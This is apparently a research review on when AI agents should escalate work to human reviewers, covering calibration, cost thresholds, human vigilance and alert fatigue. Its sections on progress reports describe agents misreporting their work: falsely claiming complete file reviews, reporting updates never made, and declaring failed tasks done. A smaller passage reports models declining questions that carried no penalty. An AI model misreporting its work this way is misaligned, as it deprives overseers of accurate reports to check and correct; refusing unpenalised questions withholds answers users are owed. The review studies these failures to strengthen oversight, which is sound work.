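The implicit threshold also doesn't show how strongly a model's decisions depend on accuracy. A model that escalates 55% of cases at an accuracy of 60% and 45% at an accuracy of 90% has an implicit threshold of 75% too, although accuracy barely affects its decisions. In several of the real curves, the escalation rate did not fall steadily as accuracy rose.

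DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju then removed the signal and used the same curves to infer each model's estimate of its own accuracy. If a model escalated 40% of cases without the signal, they took its estimate to be the accuracy at which it had escalated 40% with the signal. By this measure, the models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and type of case. GPT-5-mini looked well calibrated on average, with an estimate of 80% against a true 78%, but its estimates were as much as 38 points too low on some loan cases and 27 points too high on some Wikipedia comments. The method assumes that a model keeps the same threshold without the signal; otherwise, a change in caution would look like a change in confidence.

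### Stating the costs

The researchers next told two of the models that a wrong answer costs four times as much as an escalation, so a model should escalate when its chance of being right is below 75%. They also let the models reason for longer. The table shows how often each model followed this rule.

| | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| No costs stated, little or no reasoning | 62.0% | 64.7% |
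| Costs stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Costs stated and more reasoning | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Stating the costs hardly improved Qwen's decisions unless it could also reason about them. Reasoning alone didn't help either, because although Qwen's predictions improved, it escalated less. GPT-5-mini improved with either change alone, perhaps because its lowest setting still allows some reasoning. The runs with more reasoning used only 50 scenarios per condition, so the exact percentages are uncertain. Even in the best result, about one decision in eight was on the wrong side of the threshold, although the prompt supplied both the accuracy and the costs.

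Fine-tuning Qwen3.5-9B nearly eliminated these errors. The training data were worked answers that show how to read the accuracy from the signal, multiply the error rate by the cost ratio, and escalate if the result is above 1. The tuned model made only one error across cost ratios from 2 to 50, several ways of wording the costs, and the film task, which it had not seen in training. That error came in a case where the two options cost exactly the same.

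Without the signal, accuracy fell to about 84%. The model still followed its template and did the arithmetic correctly, but it made up the accuracy figure, usually between 75% and 85%. The 84% overstates how well the model did, because at some cost ratios any figure in that range gives the same decision. This happens at a ratio of 2, where the threshold is 50%, and at ratios of 8 or more, where it is at least 87.5%. The real accuracy matters most at a ratio of 4, where the threshold is 75%, and there the model was right only 48% to 68% of the time.

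So the model had learned to apply a probability that someone gives it. If it were told that the Open Library patch has an 85% chance of being sound and that a failure is as bad as ten reviews, it would correctly escalate. A coding agent rarely gets that probability. With invented estimates of 75% to 85% and a threshold of 0.9, the tuned model would send every patch to a human, which is safe but saves no reviews.

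### When stakes change the stated probability

Yamin and colleagues, whose paper gives the threshold as a ratio of two error costs, measure a model's belief and its choice separately. They took 200 cases from 20 public datasets in fields such as medicine, finance and equipment maintenance, and wrote each one as prose. Six small models, with 2 to 12 billion parameters, first estimated the probability of an event from the evidence alone. The average of five estimates served as the model's reference belief.

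The model was then given the same evidence in a new conversation, along with a decision to make, and gave both a probability and an action. Five pairs of costs set the threshold at about 0.91, 0.83, 0.50, 0.17 or 0.09. Each decision also appeared in eight framings with the same threshold, including an insurance policy, a bet, and a choice between a flat fee and a payment that depends on the outcome.

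In one case, a model decides whether to support a student who may drop out of university. Unnecessary support costs 100 and failing to help a student who then drops out costs 1,000, so support is worthwhile if the chance of dropping out is above about 9%. Suppose the model puts that chance at 60% before it sees the costs and 50% afterwards, then decides to do nothing. Lowering the estimate is an error, because the costs are not evidence about whether the student will drop out. Doing nothing is a separate error, because both estimates are well above 9%.

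A model's answers also vary by chance when it gets the same prompt twice, so the researchers measured this noise and removed it. The remaining shift is

√(measured shift² − noise²)

For example, a measured shift of 0.20 with noise of 0.12 leaves a shift of 0.16 after the noise is subtracted in quadrature. With a prompt that asked only for a short answer, the six models had shifts of 0.16 to 0.24. An error of that size can easily move a forecast across a threshold. Between a quarter and a half of the decisions also contradicted the probability in the same reply, compared with the half expected from a coin flip. Larger models were barely better.

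Asking the models to reason step by step reduced the contradiction rate to between 5% and 8% for the three most capable models, but the rate for the others was still 15% to 50%, even with worked examples. Step-by-step reasoning did not reliably stop the beliefs from shifting.

The researchers then fine-tuned each model on its own reference beliefs, paired with the action those beliefs imply. The training did not use the true outcomes, so it could make a model consistent but not accurate. After training on short answers, the shift in belief fell to between 0.02 and 0.12. After training on step-by-step answers, the three most capable models contradicted themselves in fewer than 2% of cases with familiar framings.

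Models' ability to act on their stated beliefs and the stability of those beliefs carried over differently to new situations. Decisions stayed about as consistent in new subject areas but got worse with unfamiliar kinds of payoff, where models trained on short answers still made 16% to 43% of their choices against their stated beliefs. Beliefs were stable across framings but shifted two to three times as much in new subject areas. Testing a model on insurance-style questions about machines therefore reveals little about how it will handle bets or decisions about patients.

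### When a cost is missing

People often ask an agent for a decision without saying what a mistake would cost. Yamin and colleagues tested this situation. In half the cases, they replaced one or both costs with an irrelevant sentence of the same length, such as one about how long the paperwork takes. The model had to either say which costs were missing and decline to decide, or confirm that nothing was missing and choose an action.

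| | Identified what was missing, if anything | Choices against its own belief when no cost was missing | Fully correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, short answers | 11–43% | not given here | at most 30% |
| Fine-tuned, short answers | 85–99.7% | 12–27% | 78–94% |
| Fine-tuned, step by step | 59–93% | 9–50% | lower than with short answers |
| Two models in sequence | 85–99.7% | 2–18% | 88–99% for five of six |

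In the first column, the untrained models scored below the 50% that a program would get by always answering "nothing is missing". Training on short answers made the models good at spotting when something was missing, but they were then mediocre at the decision itself.

The last row shows a routed system, in which one fine-tuned model checks whether the costs are complete and passes complete cases to a second model trained only to decide. This system was the most accurate for five of the six models and within two points of the best for the smallest Gemma model. Both parts already existed and needed no further training, so the gain came entirely from splitting the work.

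### Do larger models do better?

These models are small, and stronger ones might not need the training. Barkan and colleagues tested weak and strong models on coding contracts, and both made sensible choices given their own forecasts, but the test did not vary the stakes.

*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested whether ten models, including Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5-mini, would abstain more often as the penalty for a wrong answer rose. A right answer earned 1 point, and the penalty ranged from 0.1 to 100. With a penalty of 9, a model should answer only if its confidence is at least 0.9. The models answered nearly every question at every penalty, and telling them to base the choice on their confidence changed almost nothing. Their stated confidence also hardly changed with the penalty, so the fault lay in how they decided whether to answer,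 not in a shift in their confidence.

Other models have been too cautious. *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?*, a 2025 paper on risk-aware decisions, describes models that declined some questions even when a wrong answer carried no penalty. The paper hypothesizes that models struggle to weigh expected values while also solving the problem, which is consistent with the routed system's success.

The best evidence that capable models can follow stated costs comes from medicine. Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, gave 1,248 short patient descriptions to six models, each at three levels of reasoning. In one conversation the model estimated the chance that the patient needed emergency care, and in another it decided whether to send the patient to hospital. The prompt included a ratio, from 1:100 to 100:1, for how bad a missed emergency was relative to an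 unnecessary visit. The researchers worked out which ratio best explained each model's decisions.

GPT-5.4 followed the stated cost ratios closely, even with minimal reasoning. GPT-5-mini and the DeepSeek V4 models also did so when they could reason, but barely responded to the ratios when they couldn't. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 always adjusted in the right direction but too little, especially at extreme ratios. This is a practical problem for a payment system, where an accepted failure may cost as much as 50 or 100 reviews.

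GPT-5-mini took part in both experiments, so model strength alone can't explain why the results differ. One difference is that the model judged a patient's case in the medical test and its own answer in the quiz. An agent deciding whether to submit its patch is also judging its own work, so the quiz is the closer comparison. None of these experiments varied the costs for an agent judging its own work on a long task, so good results in triage are weak evidence that a coding agent will call a human at the right point.

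### Who should apply the threshold

A program can compare a forecast with a threshold in one line of code. It does so the same way every time, regardless of wording, and the operator can change the costs without retraining or retesting a model. Leaving the choice to the model adds another source of error to that in the forecast.

Wang and colleagues measured the benefit by using software to apply the correct threshold to each model's stated confidence. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, this improved the average score of all ten models at penalties of 10 or more. On a scale adjusted for the size of the penalty, Gemini 3 Flash rose from −0.52 to −0.17 and GPT-5-nano from −0.69 to almost zero. The software rule still scored worse than never answering, which would have scored exactly zero, because it corrected the models' choices about when to answer but not their overconfidence.

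An operator with enough past results can correct for some of that too. For each model in the triage study, Yamin and colleagues also chose the threshold that gave the lowest cost on cases doctors had already judged. This works even with badly calibrated probabilities, as long as they rank the cases well and their relation to outcomes stays stable. On the clear-cut cases, the models ranked emergencies above other cases very well, with an AUROC of 0.95 to 0.99. Coding agents' forecasts of their own success don't separate successful runs from failed ones well enough for any threshold to help much.

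*CATWAY* (2026), a robot decision system that applies a minimum-cost rule outside the language model, gives similar reason to work on the forecast first. On its calibration data, the choice of confidence estimate affected the cost more than the choice of rule did. More elaborate rules did no better than the minimum-cost rule, though the test favoured that rule because it scored the same cost the rule minimises.

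Software can also handle more than two options. *Bellman Language Models* (2026) uses the example of a failed test at Mozilla, the maker of Firefox. The failure may come from a real fault in a new change or from an unreliable test. Ignoring a real fault loses two hours of work, withdrawing a good change loses one hour, and asking a person takes a quarter of an hour. If b is the chance of a real fault, these options take up 2b, 1 − b and 0.25 hours on average. The program should therefore ignore the failure when b is below 0.125, withdraw the change when b is above 0.75, and ask a person in between.

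One reason to let the model choose is that its actions may contain information missing from its stated probability. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, predicted patients' true diagnoses from a model's stated probability, and then from the probability together with the model's decision. Adding the decision reduced the squared error by about 5% on average for GPT-5 with high reasoning and by 15% for Llama 4 Scout. A program that uses only the probability loses this information. The model may also detect that a change to a help page touches the payment code, while the program still uses the cost of a documentation error.

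Giving the model its own earlier estimate is a possible compromise. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) fitted a set of error costs to each model's medical decisions and checked how many decisions those costs explained. For GPT-5 with high reasoning, they explained 75% of decisions, and 100% when the prompt included the probability the model had given in a separate conversation. But these are the costs the model appeared to use, which may differ from the ones the user wants. When the researchers stated the costs they wanted, the models often adjusted their decisions too much or too little, and sometimes in the wrong direction. The models' own descriptions of the costs they were using also matched their behaviour poorly.

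For most agents, it therefore makes sense to ask for the forecast in a prompt that doesn't mention costs and let software apply the threshold. The model can still be allowed to request a review of a run that the software would accept, but not to skip a review that the software requires. The results make it easy to check whether the extra requests are worthwhile. In the running example, they are if more than one in ten of the runs they flag failed.

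## False progress reports and how people review them

Most agents describe finished work in a progress report instead of giving a probability that it succeeded. They write what they did and how well it went, and usually end by saying that the task is done. A reader who accepts the work on that basis is treating "done" as a forecast near 1. With the threshold of 0.9, accepting the work is justified only if "done" is true at least nine times in ten.

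An agent's claim that it has finished a task can be weak evidence that it succeeded. *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026) tested agents on web tasks that the researchers had made harder. Four of the six agents that read pages as text declared the task complete in 99% to 100% of runs, and 54% to 85% of those runs had failed. A claim made in nearly every run can't separate good work from bad, just as the constant forecast of 0.6 couldn't for the ten patches. Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 declared completion in only about 65% of runs, but 55% and 58% of those runs had also failed. On these tasks, a claim of completion from either model therefore justified a success forecast of less than one half.

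A reader can check the claims in a progress report one by one. If an agent writes that it read a file, but its record of commands and results has no trace of that file, the claim is false, and a program can detect this before anyone looks at the work. A forecast is harder to check, because one failed patch doesn't prove that a forecast of 85% was wrong. A report also affects where a reviewer looks, because it names files, tests and open problems. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of failures that users described, gives the example of an agent that reported updating 15 files when it had updated none of them. The user found out later. Misreported actions appeared in 679 (10.3%) of the users' descriptions.

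### Claims of a complete review

An agent overclaims when it reports work that its own record shows it did not do. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tests for overclaims with OverclaimBench, a set of five file-review tasks. Agents had to audit the security of a billing service, review an infrastructure configuration, decide whether a payments service was ready for release, vet a collection of mathematical proofs, and plan a software team's next few weeks from its backlog. Each task had between 100 and 519 files, few enough for the models to take in all at once. The prompts also asked the agents to say how they had scoped their review.

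Twelve models attempted each task 20 times. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three code reviews, which left 1,140 runs. The researchers counted a file as touched if at least one line unique to it appeared in the output of the agent's tools. Another model, Claude Opus 4.8, then compared each report with the list of untouched files.

Even by this lenient count, agents left at least one file untouched in 774 runs, or 67.9%. They disclosed this in only 152 of those runs. In another 213 they did not mention it, and in 409 they falsely claimed a complete review, so 80.4% of the reports on incomplete reviews were misleading.

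| Model | Touched every file | False claim of a complete review | Gap not mentioned | Most that a claim of completeness can be true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25 | 48 | 14 | 34% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 39 | 36 | 0 | 52% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47 | 39 | 1 | 55% |
| Grok 4.6 | 18 | 8 | 54 | 69% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 22 | 44 | 31 | 33% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 18 | 28 | 46 | 39% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41 | 34 | 22 | 55% |
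| Gemini 3.1 Pro (40 runs) | 0 | 22 | 12 | 0% |
| GLM-5.3 | 40 | 31 | 8 | 56% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 40 | 35 | 5 | 53% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 33 | 42 | 15 | 44% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 43 | 42 | 5 | 51% |
| All runs | 366 | 409 | 213 | 47% |

The last column is calculated from the others, assuming that all 366 runs that touched every file also claimed a complete review. That gives 366 true claims and 409 false ones, so 47% of the 775 claims are true. That share is lower if some of those 366 runs made no such claim. At 47%, accepting a claim without checking it makes sense only if accepting a false one is less than about 1.9 times as bad as doing the check.

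Trusting every report that doesn't mention a gap would be worse, since at most 366 of 988 such reports (37%) came from runs that touched every file. Grok 4.6 has the highest ceiling in the table because its reports seldom stated outright that the review was complete, but they often didn't mention the files it had skipped.

Each task also contained one to four planted defects, such as a billing service that stored full card numbers. The table below pools all five tasks.

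| What the agent did | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|
| Touched every file | 342 of 1,055 (32.4%) |
| Left files out and did not mention it | 273 of 650 (42.0%) |
| Left files out and claimed a complete review | 720 of 1,237 (58.2%) |
| Left files out and admitted it | 367 of 478 (76.8%) |

Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that touched every file. They missed more because they left material unread, not because they made the claim. Agents reported 83.2% of defects when they had read all the relevant lines and 1.8% when they had not. Some of the difference may also come from the mix of tasks, because defects were harder to spot in some tasks.

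The honest reports came with the worst reviews, but they gave readers a reason to check the work. A user who checked only that work could have found at most 367 of the 1,702 missed defects, or 22%. The rest were in work whose reports gave readers no such reason.

In another 1,200 runs with six Claude and GPT models, the researchers either required agents to hand parts of the review to subagents or forbade it. Requiring subagents cut incomplete reviews from 342 of 600 to 195 of 600. The ceiling on the reliability of a claim of completeness, calculated as before, rose from 55% to 81%. Claims became more reliable because more reviews were complete, not because agents became more candid. Among reviews that were still incomplete, the share with misleading reports rose from 80.7% to 93.8%.

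Smyth and colleagues suspect that training rewards convincing reports without checking that the work was done, but they did not test this. OpenAI had earlier tried to stop its o3 model from making false claims about its actions by training it on impossible tasks and rewarding honest admissions of failure. Even so, 93.6% of the incomplete reviews by the later GPT-5.6 models had misleading reports.

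These rates don't apply to agents' work in general. The researchers chose large, scattered collections of files because simpler ones did not reliably produce overclaims, and they refined the tasks mainly by testing Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against it. The count also leaves out shallow reading: in 17.8% of the runs that touched every file, the agent read less than half of the lines. Even reading a file closely may not be enough. When the researchers gave a model a single defective proof, in some runs it restated the faulty step in corrected form, approved the proof, and said it had checked the argument line by line.

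### False claims in everyday coding

OverclaimBench doesn't show how often developers get false reports in their own work. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) examines real coding sessions from public projects whose developers had agreed to log them. The paper calls a claim unfaithful if it is false or goes beyond what the agent's record supports. Of 435 reports, each from a different session, 162 (37.24%) contained at least one unfaithful claim, and 57 contained three or more.

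To find out what kinds of false claim agents make, the researchers used a separate set of 339 claims that users had challenged and agents then admitted were wrong or unsupported. Some claims fit more than one kind, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

| Kind of claim | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 69.3% | An agent passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but had sent the change to the wrong repository |
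| Misreported observation | 13.3% | An agent reported "All clean" when the output it had kept showed only that a code checker had run |
| Faulty technical explanation | 12.4% | An agent presented a guess about the cause of silent audio as fact |
| Evidence from the wrong place | 8.3% | An agent called a new version "deployed and healthy" on the basis of a health check of the old one |

Many of these claims appeared alongside real work. The 225 tests did pass, and the service the agent called healthy was running. A reviewer who looks only for signs of work will find them, so it is more useful to check whether the evidence covers what the agent claims.

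Dealing with a challenged claim took an average of 4.3 more user messages and 12.7 minutes of recorded time (median 5.6 minutes). This time includes the agent's responses and tool use but not the user's reading and thinking between messages, so it doesn't measure how much time a person spends on a review. These cases also exclude the more harmful errors that no user noticed.

Yang and colleagues also built FaithDetector, which uses GPT-6 Astra to detect unfaithful claims. It picks out the checkable claims in a report and compares each with the agent's record up to that point, guided by the kinds of error in the table. As a baseline, they gave the same model the same material and simply asked whether it could find any unfaithful claims. They tested both methods on 2,356 claims from 409 of the sampled reports.

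| | FaithDetector | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful claims caught (recall) | 86.98% | 59.71% |
| Alarms that were right (precision) | 90.93% | 78.75% |
| Macro-F1 | 93.06% | 80.42% |

F1 combines precision and recall into one number, and macro-F1 averages it over faithful and unfaithful claims. Judging by the rates, about 480 of the claims were unfaithful, and FaithDetector missed about 63 of them while the baseline missed about 195. Part of FaithDetector's lead may come from shared rules, since the same team defined the kinds of error, labelled the claims and designed the detector. The researchers did not test whether its warnings change what reviewers do. A detector of false claims can also miss failed work, because an agent can describe a failed run accurately.

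A report can also be checked against whether the task succeeded. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) counts a false success when an agent claims completion but the environment's state shows otherwise. On AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated personal apps, false successes made up 75.8% of the failures among agents that explicitly signalled completion. The three definitions leave out different things, so their rates are not comparable.

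| Study | A report is false or misleading if | Left out |
|---|---|---|
| Smyth and colleagues | The agent skipped a file and claimed a complete review or didn't mention the gap | Whether the findings are right, and skimming within files |
| Yang and colleagues | At least one claim is false or goes beyond the record | Unfinished work that no claim covers, and claims that the record can't settle |
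| *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* | The agent claimed completion and the task had failed | False details in reports on successful tasks |

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* also found that language-model judges took confident closing words as evidence that a task was complete. Escalating a run to a stronger model may therefore achieve little if that model relies on the agent's report.

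### What reviewers catch

A false report does less harm if the reader checks the work well. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people with at least basic Python skills complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others it had a silent defect, which the automated checks did not catch, and in the remaining two it had a defect that made the checks fail. Participants could read and edit the code, run their own examples and question the agent. The instructions warned them that the checks covered only basic functions.

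Participants fixed the silent defect in 28 (39%) of the 71 tasks with a recorded outcome. In 34 of the other 43 tasks, they rated their confidence in the solution 4 or 5 out of 5. They had usually done some checking, as the table shows.

| Step reached | Silent-defect tasks, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Checked something beyond the automated checks | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
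| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects without going through all these steps. The biggest drop is between checking something and checking a relevant risk. In one task, the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them from a member's bill. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero. Five times, participants had evidence of the defect on the screen but did not see what it meant.

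A detection rate of 0.39 lowers the escalation threshold, 1 − c/(dL), from 0.9 to about 0.75. But participants fixed 28% of silent defects in the first three tasks and 51% in the last three, after seeing how their first solutions had done, which raises the threshold from 0.64 to 0.81. Practice may explain some of the improvement. The rate also ranged from 8% to 75% across tasks, and from 17% among beginners to 57% among advanced programmers, so 0.39 is not a general figure for human reviewers.

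Participants may also have looked harder just after a visible failure. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects in tasks that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The second figure comes from only six people. Overall, participants did about equally well on silent defects before and after they had seen a visible failure (39% and 40%).

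The experiment varied the code and the check results, but not how the agent described its work. It therefore measured how people respond to apparent success, and the effect of a falsely confident report is only inferred from those responses.

### Better displays of an agent's work

A clearer account of what the agent did might help reviewers know where to look. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tried to design such an account for Magentic-UI, an interface for an agent that uses a web browser. They ran three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company.

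The first study used the existing display, which lists the agent's steps with summaries and screenshots. One task was to work out the savings from annual aquarium passes, and 10 of 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent had estimated a child's price it could not find, and only three participants noticed. In another task, the agent reported in its log that it had added three items to a food order, when it had added only two. The participant read the log and believed it.

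The second study compared three summaries of finished work: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a short text with links to screenshots, and a specification that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants recognized wrong answers as wrong 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the linked text and 65% with the specification. Each summary came with different tasks, so the comparison is rough. People who accepted a wrong answer often said they did so because the agent's process looked reasonable.

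In the third study, the researchers compared the old display with a new one that combined the specification with the full log. Each participant judged two right and two wrong answers with each display.

| | Old display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 73% | 77% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 11 of 24 | 11 of 24 |
| Time taken to identify a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
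| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1–7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |
| Confidence when accepting a right answer (1–7) | 5.05 | 4.71 |

The second row follows from the averages in the paper. Participants accepted the same number of wrong answers with both displays, although they identified wrong answers faster with the new one. The small gain in correct judgements came from two right answers that they had rejected with the old display.

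The change in people's confidence is more worrying. With the old display, people were less confident when they accepted a wrong answer than when they accepted a right one, so low confidence was a good reason to check again. With the new display, that difference disappeared. The samples are small, and the 95% interval for the rise in confidence about wrong answers only just excludes zero.

The way the researchers made the checklists may explain the result. They wrote the checklists by hand but based them on the agent's account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly reported as met got a green tick. Participants then saw a false report in a clearer and more convincing form. A checklist built from independent evidence might work better, but this study did not test one.

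### How developers choose what to check

People in an experiment know they are there to judge the agent's work, while developers have to decide for themselves when to check it. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers who regularly used coding agents, 12 of them at the same company. The developers rarely watched an agent work. They set limits and agreed on a plan beforehand, then did most of their checking at the end.

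Reading all the code took too long, so reviewers used shortcuts. Some judged the work by the agent's plan and assumed that the agent had followed it. Many treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct. They also skimmed the agent's summary or the list of changes for anything odd. They tended to trust the agent when the code used languages or libraries they didn't know.

These shortcuts save time, but each can fail. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* missed most of the silent defects in code that had passed its checks, and Cuadron and Gupta found that an agent's own tests are a poor indicator of whether its work is correct. Someone who skims a summary won't notice if the agent falsely claims to have read a file. People who trust the agent in unfamiliar areas check its work least where they know the least. One developer gave two agents the same prompt and felt safer when they agreed.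 But in Kaddour and colleagues' study, when three models made the same forecast about a coding task, they were usually wrong.

Some reviewers, however, distrust AI-written code and examine it more closely. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), which builds a theory from practitioners' comments, proposes that this distrust makes reviews deeper and more effective but slower. In the running example, it would raise both the detection rate d and the review cost c. The comments and interviews record what developers say they do, so they can't show how much a particular report changes the length or depth of a review.

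### Does stated confidence change when people review?

The studies of agents measure how often reports are false, and the laboratory studies measure how often people miss faults. A confident report may make people review the work later, less thoroughly or not at all, but this is an inference from the two groups of studies, supported by developers' accounts of their habits. There seems to be no published experiment that tests it directly by showing people the same agent work with different levels of stated confidence and recording whether and when they review it.

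The closest study used a language model that answered questions. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people eight hard medical questions with prepared answers, half of which were wrong. One group saw no measure of uncertainty. The others saw a single score for the whole answer, a score for each step of the argument, or shading on uncertain words. The researchers logged whether people opened the links in the answer or searched the web.

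A single score, the format closest to a success forecast, had no significant effect on how often people checked or agreed with the answer, though it made them slightly less sure of their own. Scores for each step reduced checking. People who saw them opened links on 32% of questions, compared with 56% for people who saw no scores, and searched the web on 25% instead of 34%. Their answers were no more accurate. As with the new display for Magentic-UI, more detail about the model's reasoning did not help people find errors, and here people seem to have relied on it instead of checking outside sources. But the experiment varied how the model expressed its uncertainty and not its confidence in the same answer, so it can't show whether a forecast of 95% leads to fewer reviews than one of 60%.

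Other experiments varied the AI's confidence but did not measure when people review its work. Participants in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) were more confident in their own decisions when the AI's certainty was high. In *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024), people disregarded an underconfident AI's advice more often, so the advice improved their accuracy less. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) cites an earlier finding that phrases such as "I'm not sure" made people more likely to verify an answer themselves. These results make an effect on review timing plausible, but they don't show how large it would be for someone deciding whether to open a finished patch.

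*Information Needs in Code Review* (2026) describes a planned study that comes closer to that decision. Reviewers would see real changes written by agents, either alone, with the agent's full record, or with evidence extracted from that record. The main measure would be how often reviewers approve incorrect changes, and the study would also record review time. It would vary the evidence but not the agent's confidence. A team that already logs its reviews could test the effect of reports itself by hiding the agent's report for a random half of its runs, then comparing when reviewers open the code and how many faults they find.

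## How frequent escalation weakens human review

With a threshold of 0.9, reviewers find nothing wrong in most of the runs they read. If a well-calibrated agent gives each of 20 runs an 85% chance of success, a person reads all 20, and about 17 are sound. The running example assigns each needless intervention a cost of 1 unit, which covers the reviewer's time. The true cost is higher if reading sound work makes people worse at spotting the next fault.

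### False alarms and misses

Researchers who study warning systems distinguish compliance, which is acting when a warning sounds, from reliance, which is carrying on with other work while it is silent. In *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006) tested whether false alarms weaken only compliance and missed events weaken only reliance. They had 32 students track a drifting target with a joystick while watching a hard-to-read gauge. The students had to press a key when the gauge left its safe range, which happened in 40 of 80 trials. One group had no help. For the others, a voice announced these failures. It made no errors for one group, gave 32 false alarms for another, and missed 32 of the 40 failures for the third.

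| Help from the voice | Average response time to a failure | Response time when the voice announced it | Ability to tell failures from normal trials (d′, higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.82 s | – | 3.03 |
| Perfect | 0.42 s | 0.41 s | 3.20 |
| 32 false alarms | 1.91 s | 1.69 s | 2.04 |
| 32 misses | 0.88 s | 0.37 s | 2.61 |

The voice with false alarms never missed a failure, yet the students who heard it were slower and less accurate than those with no help. They seem to have double-checked the gauge after each alert. They also tracked the target worse before any alert had sounded, which suggests that they kept watching the gauge instead of relying on the voice's silence. Misses weakened only this reliance on silence. Dixon and colleagues suggest that false alarms do more harm partly because people notice them at once but may not notice a miss.

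Even in the false-alarm group, 40 of the 72 alerts were right, while only 3 of the 20 runs forecast at 85% would contain a fault. But the students were doing two tasks at once and had only seconds to respond, so the size of the effect may be different in code review. Results from driving simulators are mixed. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* cites studies in which drivers' compliance hardly changed with the false-alarm rate, and one in which drivers who had learned to ignore an unreliable warning coped better when it missed a hazard.

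Bonafide, Lin and colleagues filmed 36 nurses at work in a children's hospital for *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time*. Of the alarms about a patient's condition, 87% in intensive care and 99% on an ordinary ward needed no action. The more needless alarms a patient had set off in the previous two hours, the longer nurses took to respond to the next one. The study was too small to adjust for how busy the nurses were or how ill the patients were. In a later study, according to HealthExec's *Nurse response times vary with pediatric monitor alarms*, response times rose by 15% with each hour of a shift. But nurses responded to alarms for lethal heart rhythms in 1.2 minutes and to other alarms in 10.4 minutes, so they were still judging which ones mattered.

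Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, looked for the cause of alert fatigue in the records of 112 primary care clinicians. Clinicians did not accept a new reminder less often over the following months, as they would if they simply tired of seeing it, and those with more patients were no less responsive. But for each additional reminder per visit, clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a given reminder, and they also accepted fewer when more of the reminders were repeats about the same patient. This suggests that removing repeats and spacing out prompts could help more than redesigning them to look new.

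A more reliable agent fails less often, but its reviewer may catch a smaller share of the failures. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* describes research in which people were more likely to miss a system's failures when the system was highly reliable. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* explains that people also get worse at detecting rare, unpredictable events the longer they watch for them.

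### One dangerous command among many prompts

Many coding agents ask for permission before running certain commands, so each prompt escalates a single action instead of a finished run. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment on how well 1,053 paid professional testers handled these prompts. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode, in which a model checks actions and blocks risky ones, stopped 937, or 89%.

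The testers stopped about 17% of the commands that appeared early in a session but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's rate stayed flat. Some of the drop in the testers' rate may be a selection effect, because people who approve commands without reading them get through more prompts.

Testers approved 800 commands that auto mode stopped, and they caught 6 of the 116 that it let through, or about 5%. If testers had reviewed everything that passed the check and behaved the same way, the combined catch rate would have been 89.6% instead of 89.0%.

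Anthropic sells Claude Code and published these results to explain why it was making auto mode the default. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. They also worked in an environment set up for the study, so a bad command could not damage their own projects. A developer with real files at stake might read more carefully.

An independent experiment found a much higher catch rate. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant. Those who had to approve all 18 of its actions blocked 59.6% of the ones that went beyond the task. The prompts described each action in plain language, and 18 were too few to cause much fatigue. The 13.6% figure is therefore not a general estimate of human vigilance.

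### What a low catch rate does to the threshold

For a reviewer who catches a share d of failures, the escalation threshold is 1 − c/(dL). In the running example, the threshold is 0.41 at a catch rate of 17% and about 0.26 at 13.6%. At 5%, review is never worthwhile, because even when the work is certain to have failed, a review saves only 0.5 units on average and costs 1.

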